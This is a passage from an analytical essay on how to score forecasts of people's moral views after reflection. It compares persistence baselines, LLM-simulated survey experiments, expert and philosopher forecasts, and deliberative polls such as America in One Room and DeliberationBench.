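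The American reversal is a more awkward case for the theory, because in the 2021 test homosexuality was one of its successes, with an average squared error of 3.7 against 14.9 for the last value. The theory's defenders can say that political events have passing effects while arguments press constantly in one direction, so that opinion will recover. But the theory also makes a claim about conservatives. In the researchers' mathematical model, arguments of all kinds sway conservatives equally, so conservatives drift towards whatever view they meet most often. If c is the share of conservatives who accept the favoured view and l the share of liberals who do, the change in c at each step is

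d × s × q × (l − c)

where d is the chance of hearing an argument, s the chance that it persuades and q the liberal share of the population. As long as acceptance is higher among liberals, it can only rise among conservatives. Among Republicans, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share who find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 56% in 2022 to 35% in 2026, while among Democrats it hardly changed and is now 81%. Republicans are not quite the same people as the model's conservatives, but a fall of 21 points is movement in the wrong direction, and it has lasted four years.

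### Reflection, replacement, events and politics

All these studies predict a percentage, which can change without anyone reconsidering their views, most simply because older people die and younger people reach adulthood. In 2021, 79% of Americans under 30 accepted same-sex relations, compared with 53% of those aged 65 and over. If young adults replaced older ones amounting to 5% of the adult population over the next three years, acceptance would rise by 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 points even if no one changed their mind.

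Replacement can't explain the reversal, because it would have raised acceptance, which instead fell by seven to ten points in every age group. It doesn't fully explain the long rise either. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* argues that American opinion on moral issues has changed too fast for differences between generations to explain, and that individuals on both sides have become more liberal. So people did change their minds, but this doesn't show whether they did so by reflecting.

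Politics is the more likely cause of the recent fall. Gallup notes that it came as conservative leaders attacked diversity programmes, and the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026) reports that legislators in at least 11 states have proposed measures against same-sex marriage. People who follow their party's lead on a moral question may change their answers without weighing any reasons. But in 2026 Gallup also recorded its lowest figures ever for the moral acceptability of birth control and gambling, which have not been central to that political dispute. The cause may be broader, or the 2026 sample may just have included more people with strict views.

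People's party affiliations can change. *Moral Power* used four panel studies, which interviewed the same people repeatedly between 1992 and 2012. It found that party and religion shaped people's views on abortion and gay rights, and that those views also led some people to change their party or religious commitments. Ghenis's figures may partly reflect such changes. Between 2021 and 2024, acceptance fell by five points among Democrats, two among independents and seven among Republicans, yet by seven overall. If the mix of parties had stayed the same, the overall fall could have been seven points only if nearly everyone were a Republican. The mix in the sample must therefore have changed, either because people switched party or because different kinds of people answered.

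The effects of events are harder to separate from those of reflection, because an event can prompt people to reflect. Someone who watched the video of George Floyd's death and decided that the police treat Black people unjustly may have reasoned about the question more carefully than they had in years. Researchers could begin to distinguish the two effects by reinterviewing the same people and asking what had changed their minds, but not by surveying a separate sample each time.

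Ghenis wants forecasts of what people would value after long reflection in conditions of abundance, as a guide to what AI systems should aim for. He thinks the 2024 figure is probably noise around a liberal trend. Apart from the trend itself, the main evidence for this reading is that 67% of people in the top quarter of incomes accept same-sex relations, compared with 43% in the bottom quarter. Ghenis concedes that education and city life might explain the gap. Even if income does change people's views, calling that change reflection assumes that richer people have thought harder. We also can't score a forecast of what humanity would think under conditions that may never arise, whatever the next survey finds.

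The dated forecasts can be scored. In the preprint, GPT-4o predicts 66% acceptance in 2030, with an 80% interval from 57% to 75%. A persistence baseline, which carries the 2024 figure forward, predicts 55%. *Simulating Values* gives 62% for the same year, with an interval from 49% to 75%, so an evaluator would first have to know which of the two forecasts to score.

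## Expert forecasters and ethicists

Polls and past trends can't help predict what people will conclude about a moral question that nobody has polled, so a forecaster would probably ask an expert. The forecaster could ask how many people will accept a verdict after a day of discussion, or whether the verdict is right. An ethicist may answer either question well and the other badly. She might have an excellent argument that eating meat is wrong but no idea how many people it will persuade, while a pollster with no special insight into ethics might predict that number to within a few percentage points.

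Only a prediction of what people will endorse on reflection is a forecasting baseline. An ethicist's own moral verdict becomes a forecast if we assume that people will come to agree with her, and that assumption needs its own probability.

### Forecasting how messages change attitudes

The largest relevant test of expert prediction used experiments on attitudes. In a typical one, researchers show some participants a message and the others a neutral text or nothing, then ask everyone the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

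In July 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that covered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, descriptions of imaginary Americans along with each experiment's messages and questions. GPT-4 simulated these people's answers, and the researchers calculated treatment effects from them. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorised results can't be the whole explanation. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects in an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments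 Using Large Language Models*.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were lower there, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, its predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones. Göschel (2026) reports in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* that human forecasters also overestimated the effects.

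These outcomes differ from endorsement on reflection because survey experiments usually measure attitudes soon after the message, most of those attitudes are not moral verdicts, and the forecasts are about group averages. But forecasting the effect of reflection includes forecasting the effect of arguments, so the exaggeration still matters.

### Why a perfect correlation can be worthless

Correlation doesn't measure exaggeration, as the example of the five verdicts showed. Suppose a forecaster predicts exactly double every real effect, so that she says 6 percentage points when a message raises support by 3. Her forecasts have a correlation of 1 with the real effects. But if t is the real effect, her squared error is (2t − t)² = t², the same as for someone who always predicts no effect, (0 − t)² = t². Her forecasts would help someone choose the most persuasive message from a list, but as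 estimates of the effects they are no more accurate than assuming that every message has no effect.

Real forecasters also make errors that aren't simple exaggeration, and these move the break-even point. Write f for the forecast. The average squared error is

mean(f²) − 2 × mean(ft) + mean(t²)

The last term is the error of always predicting zero. The forecaster therefore beats zero only if

b = mean(ft) / mean(f²) > ½

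Here b is the slope of the line through the origin that best predicts real effects from forecasts. It is 1 for a forecaster who doesn't exaggerate and exactly one half for the one who doubles everything. The table shows what happens when the correlation, measured from zero instead of from the average effect, is a still impressive 0.85:

| Forecaster | Correlation | Squared error, relative to always predicting zero |
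|---|---|---|
| Always predicts zero | none | 1.00 |
| Doubles every real effect | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forecasts typically twice the real size | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| The same forecasts, multiplied by 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

GPT-4's reported figures are close to those in the third row, so its unadjusted predictions may well have had larger squared errors than a forecast of no effect.

The remedy, shown in the last row, is to multiply every forecast by b. The remaining error is 1 − r² times the zero forecast's error, where r is the correlation. Rescaling doesn't change the correlation or the ranking of messages, and it can't make a forecaster who knows nothing do much better than the zero forecast, because her b will be close to zero.

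Researchers have to estimate the multiplier b from some studies and apply it to others, keeping all of a study's effects in the same group because they often share a control group. If b were fitted to the test data, the rescaled forecasts could never do worse than the baseline of always predicting no effect, since setting b to zero reproduces that baseline. Researchers should also rescale the human experts' forecasts in the same way. Otherwise, an AI system could win merely because only its exaggeration had been corrected.

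A multiplier from one field may not suit another. The right multiplier is the correlation between forecasts and real effects, times the typical size of real effects divided by the typical size of forecasts. When forecasts are typically twice as large as real effects, a drop in the correlation from 0.85 to 0.4 lowers the right multiplier from 0.425 to 0.2. Anyone forecasting the effects of moral arguments therefore needs at least a few real experiments with moral arguments. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when such corrections make estimates more precise, and offer software for dividing a budget between collecting human answers and generating predictions.

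### Newer models and moral subjects

Exaggeration seems to be a smaller problem for recent models, at least in economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, and asked them to predict each effect directly instead of simulating participants. The main score was squared error, in squared standard deviations. On 862 effects from 21 papers that appeared from May 2026 onwards, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.021. Always predicting zero scored 0.040, and predicting the average effect from the other papers scored 0.035. Astra's skill was 0.47 against zero and 0.39 against the average.

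For Astra and two Anthropic models, lines fitted to forecasts and real effects had slopes between 0.86 and 0.90, so their forecasts needed only a little shrinking. We can't tell whether this is because the models are better or because Vivalt asked for the effects directly.

Part of Astra's remaining error came from the limited samples in the studies, which add the square of the standard error to every forecast's expected squared error. On the questions for which Vivalt had standard errors, subtracting this amount left Astra with a squared error of 0.0145, while the zero forecast still had 0.038. An evaluator of endorsement forecasts for groups should make the same correction, because the noise from small panels would otherwise hide much of the difference between forecasters.

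Vivalt's study is a preprint, its benchmarks are simple rules rather than economists' forecasts, and a few papers account for much of the error. Moral subjects may also be harder to predict. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but found that experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas could be very hard to predict. In the study Ohio State University described, models exaggerated moral ratings in both directions, which rescaling could partly correct.

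Even an excellent forecast of an argument's effect on a group barely improves forecasts about individuals. If an argument will raise acceptance of a verdict from 40% to 46%, forecasting 46% instead of 40% for a randomly chosen member of the group improves the expected Brier score only from 0.252 to 0.248. A test of whether an AI system can predict how arguments move opinion should therefore ask it to forecast the share of a group that will accept the verdict, where that ability will be easier to detect.

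### One expert or many

GPT-4 matched the pooled forecasts of many people, which is harder than matching one of them. The reason is an identity that holds for any set of forecasts of the same quantity:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three ethicists forecast that 50%, 70% and 90% of a group will accept a verdict, and 60% do. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.037. Their average forecast is 70%, with a squared error of 0.01. The difference of 0.027 is the variance of their forecasts. Whenever the experts disagree, their average forecast therefore has a lower squared error than they do on average, and the same holds for Brier scores.

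Averaging experts' forecasts can greatly increase their correlation with real effects. If single experts' forecasts correlate at 0.4 with real effects and at 0.25 with one another, the average of 119 experts' forecasts correlates at 0.79 with real effects. An AI system with a correlation of 0.7 would then be far better than a typical expert but worse than the pool. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, pooled the forecasts of 119 experts on a study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The pool had a correlation of 0.87 with the real effects, against 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. This provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 would beat a particular expert by a wide margin, but it is a stronger result than beating one expert would have been.

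Pooling removes only the errors that experts don't share. If every expert predicts effects twice their true size, their average will also be twice the true size. This is one reason to expect combined forecasts from people and AI systems to do better, since their errors may differ. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

A hospital that would otherwise ask one ethicist can reasonably compare an AI system with one ethicist, but a company that says its system predicts moral opinion better than ethicists do needs to show that the system beats a pool of them.

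### General forecasting tournaments

AI systems have recently caught up with pools of very good human forecasters on questions about politics, economics and other public events. They now equal or beat the best humans on these traditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026). In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test, several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). But the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024, and the comparison relies on extrapolation, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters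 on ForecastBench*.

There are good reasons to doubt that this skill carries over to moral endorsement. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) attributes the systems' main advantage to research, since an AI system can do in half an hour what would take a person a week, but there may be nothing to look up about what a private citizen will think of euthanasia after reflection. Some ForecastBench questions also come with a market price, which is a pooled forecast. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 forecasters reliably beat the price they were given, and no such market exists for a study participant's moral views.

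Endorsement forecasts are also often conditional, such as a forecast of what someone will think if she spends an hour with the arguments. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that the specialists it consulted thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

### Philosophers' predictions of ordinary people's answers

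Philosophers often write that "we" would judge a case in a certain way, which is an informal prediction about other people. Experimental philosophers test such claims with surveys, and some have called the results surprising. *The Folk Probably Do Think What You Think They Think* (Dunaway, Edmonds and Manley, 2013) checked whether philosophers could have predicted those results.

They chose four published studies whose results someone had described as surprising. The topics were intentional action, two questions about causation, and moral responsibility in a world where everything is determined in advance. They sent the thought experiments to faculty and graduate students at highly ranked philosophy departments, and 331 people responded. They told respondents not to make predictions about any study they had heard of.

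In one study, by Joshua Knobe, the chairman of a company approves a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will harm the environment. In another version, he knows that it will help the environment, but again cares only about profit. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally but did not help it intentionally. The philosophers were asked to predict whether people would call the harm intentional significantly more often than the help, significantly less often, or neither. Of those who made a prediction, 79% were right. On the other three studies, between 84% and 93% were right.

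In *Are Philosophers Good Intuition Predictors?*, Liao reanalysed the data and argued that they make individual philosophers look more accurate than they are. Among the 237 respondents who made at least three predictions, only 48% got every prediction right, and the median philosopher was wrong about one time in five. The majority was right on all four studies because pooling cancels individual errors. Pooled forecasters had the same advantage over GPT-4's other possible rivals, but a philosopher working alone does not have it.

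Much of the variation between respondents could be luck, though Liao takes it as a sign that some philosophers predict better than others. If every philosopher had the same chance of being right on a given study, and their errors were independent, about 53% would get all four right and 37% would get one wrong. Liao found 48% and 36%. Only the share who got everything wrong, 3%, is clearly larger than luck would produce. Four questions per person are too few to identify the good predictors and form a panel from them.

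The philosophers' accuracy also lacks a proper baseline. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, but Liao points out that ordinary people also do better than chance at predicting the results of psychological research. Without predictions from non-philosophers on the same questions, we can't credit any of the accuracy to philosophical training. Familiarity with surveys may have helped. Respondents who had heard of at least one of the four studies got 85.5% of their other predictions right, compared with 78.8% for those who had heard of none, though Liao calls this analysis exploratory.

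The philosophers predicted the direction of a difference between two groups' immediate answers. Someone can get that right while being badly wrong about the share of people who say "yes". The study also didn't ask participants to reconsider their answers. It is decent evidence that philosophers, taken together, know how ordinary people first react to strange cases, but it provides no evidence about whether they can forecast considered judgments.

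Experts may also expect people's answers to change more than they do. Knobe later reviewed a series of experiments in which a manipulation had remarkably little effect on people's philosophical intuitions, and admitted that he would have wrongly predicted a large effect in every one. He picked experiments with that result, so they don't show how often he is wrong in general. Still, GPT-4 made the same error, and the persistence baseline would have avoided it.

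Liao called the 2013 test the only one of its kind at the time, and there seems to have been none since. No one appears to have asked ethicists for the probability that people will endorse a moral verdict after reflection and then scored the answers. Most of the experts in the experiments on attitudes, and most of the social scientists who forecast societal trends, were not moral philosophers. We therefore don't know how good a baseline ethicists would be, but researchers could find out by adding a short questionnaire for ethicists to a study.

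### From an ethicist's verdict to a probability

An ethicist may say that an act is wrong without making a prediction. To forecast from her verdict, a researcher needs to know how often people in earlier studies moved towards or away from such verdicts.

In an invented earlier study, 60 of 100 people agreed with the ethicist before reflection, and 54 of them still agreed afterwards. Of the 40 who disagreed, 10 came round to her view. The forecast for new people is then a 90% chance of agreement with the ethicist for those who already agree and 25% for those who don't. If the new people behave in the same way, the Brier scores are:

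| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Everyone will agree with the ethicist, stated as certain | 0.360 |
| 64% chance of agreement for everyone | 0.230 |
| Persistence, stated as an 84% chance of keeping one's view | 0.134 |
| Ethicist's verdict and starting view together (90% or 25%) | 0.129 |

The ethicist's verdict improves on the persistence baseline by only about 4%, although people moved towards her verdict at two and a half times the rate they moved away from it. If the two rates had been equal, her verdict would have added nothing to knowing where each person started.

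Even the 4% might not be to her credit, because random answers alone make people in the minority switch more often. In the earlier life-stories example, 44% of those who gave the minority answer switch on retest, compared with 18% of the majority. An ethicist who always sided with the majority would appear to have persuaded 44% of the people who disagreed with her, even though she had no influence on them. Researchers can avoid this by using verdicts on which ethicists reject the popular view, and by retesting a group that does no reflecting. Where ethicists disagree, the share of a panel that accepts the verdict is a better input than one member's opinion.

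Pinillos, Smith and colleagues, in *Philosophy's New Challenge*, found that ordinary people's answers about cases like the chairman's were more likely to resemble philosophers' when they had better conditions for thinking. This is a single finding about whether an act was intentional, so it would be rash to assume the same effect on views about abortion or taxation. Philosophers could also have reached their views through training that an hour of reflection doesn't reproduce.

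### Approval of ethical advice

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In a companion study, evaluators slightly preferred an earlier GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary people.

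Average ratings can differ significantly even when preferences are very divided. If GPT-4o's advice were rated a fifth of a standard deviation higher than Appiah's on average, a randomly drawn rating of its advice would be higher than a randomly drawn rating of his only about 56% of the time.

We couldn't infer even from a larger difference how many people will later endorse GPT-4o's verdicts. A reader can find advice thoughtful and reject its conclusion. She may also call it correct because it repeats what she already believed, in which case persistence predicts her later view and the advice adds nothing to the forecast. If Appiah and GPT-4o recommend the same thing, as they may often do, the ratings can't be evidence for one verdict over another.

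Style is a further problem. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and the participants rated GPT-4's higher than the human ones. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to GPT-4's style and notes that undergraduates wrote the human texts. Fluent prose may win immediate approval without affecting what a reader thinks six months later. To reduce differences in style, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to follow before comparing the two on 20 dilemmas.

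A test of later endorsement would use dilemmas on which the two advisers disagree. Researchers would record participants' views, randomly assign them to read one adviser or neither, and ask for their views again months later. The shift towards each adviser's verdict, minus the shift among people who read neither, would give the probabilities that approval ratings can't provide.

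## Deliberative polls: forecasting opinion after organised discussion

To score forecasts of what people think after reflection, researchers need studies that give people time and material to reflect on and then record their answers. Deliberative polls do both. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them in the 1980s to find out what a cross-section of the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it properly. Organisers have held more than 150 of them in 50 countries, according to Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*

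### How a deliberative poll works

1. The organisers invite a random sample of the population.
2. Participants answer a survey about specific proposals, often on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).
3. They read a briefing that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal.
4. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups.
5. They put questions to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
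6. They answer the same survey again.

Some polls also have a control group, whose members answer both surveys but get no briefing and join no discussion. Some have a follow-up survey months later.

The second survey is among the closest recorded outcomes to endorsement on reflection, though it is still only an approximation. Participants have heard arguments from people who disagree with them, over a much longer period than the eight minutes in the Oxford and Ought study. The wording and the process are also fixed in advance. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) use the term "full-consideration" attitude for the view someone would hold with unlimited information and thought, and they accept that nobody knows what that view is.

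### Objections to the second survey as an outcome

People like approval and avoid disagreement, so a group might converge on one view, drift towards the extreme it already leaned to, or follow its male, richer and better-educated members. Luskin and colleagues looked for these patterns in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 group-issue pairs, and found that none was strong or routine. On average, groups converged very slightly, but they moved slightly away from the nearer extreme and from the views of their more advantaged members. Fishkin is a co-author, so these findings come from an interested party. They are also averages, so pressure that pushed one group up and another down would cancel out.

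*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on what changes people's opinions. The study used language models to code 6,232 statements from 116 online discussion groups. When a group's statements about a proposal were more supportive, its members' opinions shifted further in favour of the proposal, even among those who had said nothing about it. The relationship was stronger when speakers justified their points, as one would expect if people respond to reasons. However, the coding counted "examples or anecdotes" as justification, and a persuasive anecdote can be a poor reason. The analysis is also observational.

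A second objection is that the organisers choose the briefing and the experts, which can bias the result. Vetting by people on both sides can reduce this bias, but no selection is completely neutral. A forecaster is therefore predicting what people will think after one particular briefing, so the evaluator should include that briefing in the outcome's definition and show it to her.

Random invitations don't produce a random sample of participants, because people willing to give up several hours or a weekend to discuss policy are unusual. Organisers pay participants, which helps. Randomly assigning volunteers to discussion or control makes the two groups comparable, but doesn't make either typical of the public.

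The most important objection here is that deliberative polls mostly ask about policies. Someone may stop supporting a monthly cash grant for every adult when she learns what it would cost, without changing her view of what society owes the poor. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) count only seven questions about abstract values among the 72 opinion questions in America in One Room, a 2019 poll of 526 American voters. Many moral verdicts also depend on facts, such as whether a farming practice causes pain, but I expect new information to change policy views more than it changes most moral verdicts.

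### How much opinion moves

Fishkin and Robert Luskin wrote in a 2005 review that substantial net changes in average opinion are not uncommon in deliberative polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). Measuring how much individuals move, and how much of that movement is due to deliberation, requires a control group.

Goyal and colleagues had control groups for two online polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls. The 2023 poll, on AI chatbots, had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls. The researchers compared pairs of people and measured how often the one who supported a proposal more in the first survey also supported it more in the second. If all answers were random, this would happen 50% of the time.

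| Median question | 2022, deliberated | 2022, control | 2023, deliberated | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people in the same order both times | 62% | 65% | 66% | 69% |
| Movement toward the group mean | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |
| Implied slope | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The first row converts the rank correlations that Goyal and colleagues report. Deliberation reshuffled people on nearly every question, but only by about three percentage points more than answering the survey twice. Most of the reshuffling also occurred among people who had discussed nothing. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, address this by defining persuasion as a change in the systematic part of someone's preference, separate from measurement error.

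### Movement toward the group mean as a baseline

The second row of the table gives the correlation between people's first answers and the change in their answers, with the sign reversed. It is positive because people who started high tended to come down and people who started low tended to go up. Call it m, and let b be the slope of the line that predicts second answers from first ones. If answers are equally spread out in both surveys, then

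b = 1 − 2m²

With a slope of 0.30, a participant who starts three points above the group mean will, on average, end up about one point above it. The natural baseline is therefore

forecast = group mean + b × (first answer − group mean)

If we ignore any shift in the group mean and measure error in units of the variance of people's answers, this forecast has an average squared error of 1 − b². The error is 2(1 − b) for repeating everyone's first answer (plain persistence) and 1 for forecasting the group mean for everyone. For b = 0.30, the three errors are 0.91, 1.40 and 1.00, so plain persistence was worse than ignoring people's first answers.

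Persistence beats the group mean only if b is above one half, and all four slopes in the table are below that. Allowing for the small fall in spread on the median question raises them slightly, but not above one half. The topics were probably unfamiliar, so many first answers may have been close to guesses. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's moral dilemmas, the correlation of 0.66 between ratings a week apart implies a slope of about 0.66, so persistence would easily beat the group mean. An evaluator should estimate the slope from earlier data on similar questions instead of assuming that persistence is strong or weak.

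People can move toward the mean without the group coming closer to agreement, because others can move outwards and take their place. In the 2022 poll, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions among people who deliberated, but on only two among controls.

These calculations exclude people who had no opinion in either survey. Among those who deliberated in 2022, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3%. The persistence baseline forecasts that people will repeat their first answer, so it needs another rule for those who started with no opinion, such as forecasting the group mean.

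Persistence is a stronger baseline for a group's average or share than for individuals, because much of the individual movement cancels out. In America in One Room, for example, average agreement with hostile statements about the other party fell by only 0.21 points on the ten-point scale.

### The second survey or the follow-up

America in One Room had a control group and a follow-up about a year later. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found that people who had deliberated still differed significantly from the controls in their voting intentions and in how they voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement. The result is evidence that a weekend of discussion can have lasting effects, but not that any particular change of opinion lasted.

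How well the persistence baseline scores can depend on which survey is used. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 40% before deliberation to 52% after it, then falls to 44% a year later. The persistence forecast of 40% has a squared error of 0.0144 on the second survey and 0.0016 on the follow-up.

The second survey is the better test of a claim about what people think once they have heard the arguments, because they haven't yet forgotten what they learned and few other events have had time to affect their answers. But a claim about people's settled views needs the follow-up survey, with a control group to show how much opinion would have changed without the discussion. Researchers can ask for a separate forecast of each survey's results.

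### DeliberationBench

Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls to judge whether language models influence people in a desirable way. They reasoned that if talking to a model changes people's views much as a deliberative poll does, its influence is less worrying. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans gave their views on proposals from one of 12 topics, had a text conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave their views again. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss their topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel.

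The 65 proposals came from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine of the proposals concerned American policy on taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and the others concerned how chatbots should behave. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated, with p = 0.02 for the policy proposals and p = 0.01 for the chatbot proposals.

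The strength of a relationship can be roughly estimated from its p-value if the number of cases is known. If the test was an ordinary correlation across independent proposals, both results correspond to a correlation of a little over 0.4, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.7. Noise in both sets of averages weakens the correlation, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, so the true relationship may be stronger. The true interval is probably wider, because the proposals aren't independent. Three of them, for instance, ask about ranked-choice voting in different elections.

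The association was not significant in the control group, which talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic produced the resemblance. That is plausible, but the control group was only a third the size of the other, so its averages were noisier. A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but hardly changed after the conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given answers that users wanted to hear, though the study did not test this.

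### From influence to forecasting

DeliberationBench measures influence, not forecasting. No model predicted a poll's result or stated a probability, so calibration can't be checked. A model could move people in the same direction as a poll without being able to predict that direction, or predict the poll perfectly without changing anyone's mind. The positive correlation also doesn't test the size of the changes, as with the exaggerated forecasts of treatment effects.

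The same polls could serve as a forecasting test. Each model would receive the wording of a proposal, the results of the first survey, the briefing and a description of the event. It would output a probability distribution for the share of participants who support the proposal in the second survey, with support defined in advance as, say, an answer of 7 or higher. The forecast would be graded with the continuous ranked probability score. The persistence baseline would be the share in the first survey, with a spread estimated from other polls.

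A researcher could build another baseline from the conversations by taking each proposal's average change after a ten-minute chat, rescaling it using other polls, and adding it to the first-survey result. If the correlation is 0.43, this would remove at most about 18% of the squared error left after predicting the same average change for every proposal. That is a modest gain for an experiment with thousands of participants, but an AI system that matched it without the experiment would be useful.

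The forecasts should be of future polls to rule out leakage. Researchers would also need many polls, because proposals from one event share a briefing and members of a discussion group may change their minds together. Even if participants answered independently, a share based on 523 people would have a standard error of about two percentage points. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark assumes a different random sample would not have changed its mind in a dramatically different way.

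### Imputed informed opinion

Political scientists have a cheaper way to estimate what the public would think if it knew more. Larry Bartels, Scott Althaus and others developed it in the 1990s. They use a survey that includes a test of knowledge, and fit a regression such as

log-odds of support = a + b × knowledge + c × characteristics + d × (knowledge × characteristics)

The characteristics include age, income and education. The last term allows the effect of knowledge to vary with these characteristics. The researchers then set everyone's knowledge to the highest level, leave the characteristics unchanged, and calculate the share who would support the proposal.

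An invented example shows why the characteristics matter:

| Group | Share of the public | Endorse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, less informed | 40% | 30% |
| Rural, well informed | 10% | 40% |
| Urban, less informed | 30% | 50% |
| Urban, well informed | 20% | 70% |

At present, 45% of the public endorse the verdict. Among well-informed people the figure is 60%, but two-thirds of them live in cities, compared with half of the public. The imputed informed opinion is 55%, the share of the public that would endorse the verdict if everyone answered as well-informed people in the same kind of area do.

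The method assumes that less informed people, if they knew more, would think like well-informed people with similar characteristics. But people who follow politics closely may differ from others in ways the survey doesn't measure, and they may have learned their party's position along with the facts. The kind of knowledge also matters. Martin Gilens argued in 2001 that tests of general political knowledge miss the effect of facts about the specific policy. *Attitudes to biotechnology* similarly compares the effects of general scientific knowledge with those of knowledge about modern genetics.

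Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared imputed opinion with the results of a deliberative poll, using the same respondents. Both methods indicated that political awareness has a strong effect across a range of prominent policy areas, which supports the general idea behind the baseline. But the two methods can still give different figures for a particular proposal, so an evaluator has to score the imputed share for each proposal against the second survey.

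A forecast should probably move only part of the way from surveyed opinion to imputed opinion, because a weekend of discussion doesn't make everyone as well informed as the best-informed member of the public. In the example, a forecaster might start at 45% and use earlier polls to decide how far to move towards 55%. An AI system that beats this adjusted figure would show that it has information about the effects of deliberation that an ordinary survey can't provide.

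### Simulated participants

Wali and Tayyab came closer to testing predicted changes of opinion. They used five language models to simulate the participants in America in One Room, basing each simulated person on 13 demographic facts about a real one. The models answered the survey questions, read balanced policy briefings, and answered again. Wali and Tayyab focused on five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether "those people" think clearly. The real participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points.

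Treating each model's average change as a forecast allows a comparison with persistence:

| Forecaster | Forecast change in hostility | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

Persistence, which forecasts no change in opinion, beats all five. Claude, Gemini and Llama predicted the direction of change correctly, but the changes they predicted were five to seven times too large. GPT-5.1's simulated people became more hostile, whichever party they supported.

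The comparison is a little unfair because the models only read briefings, while the real participants also talked to supporters of the other party. These conversations may well have reduced hostility more than reading about tax policy did. Newer models are also available, and nobody asked these ones directly for a forecast. But a further experiment suggests that the simulated changes had little to do with weighing arguments. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1's and Gemini's simulations, more than three times the change among real people who had deliberated.

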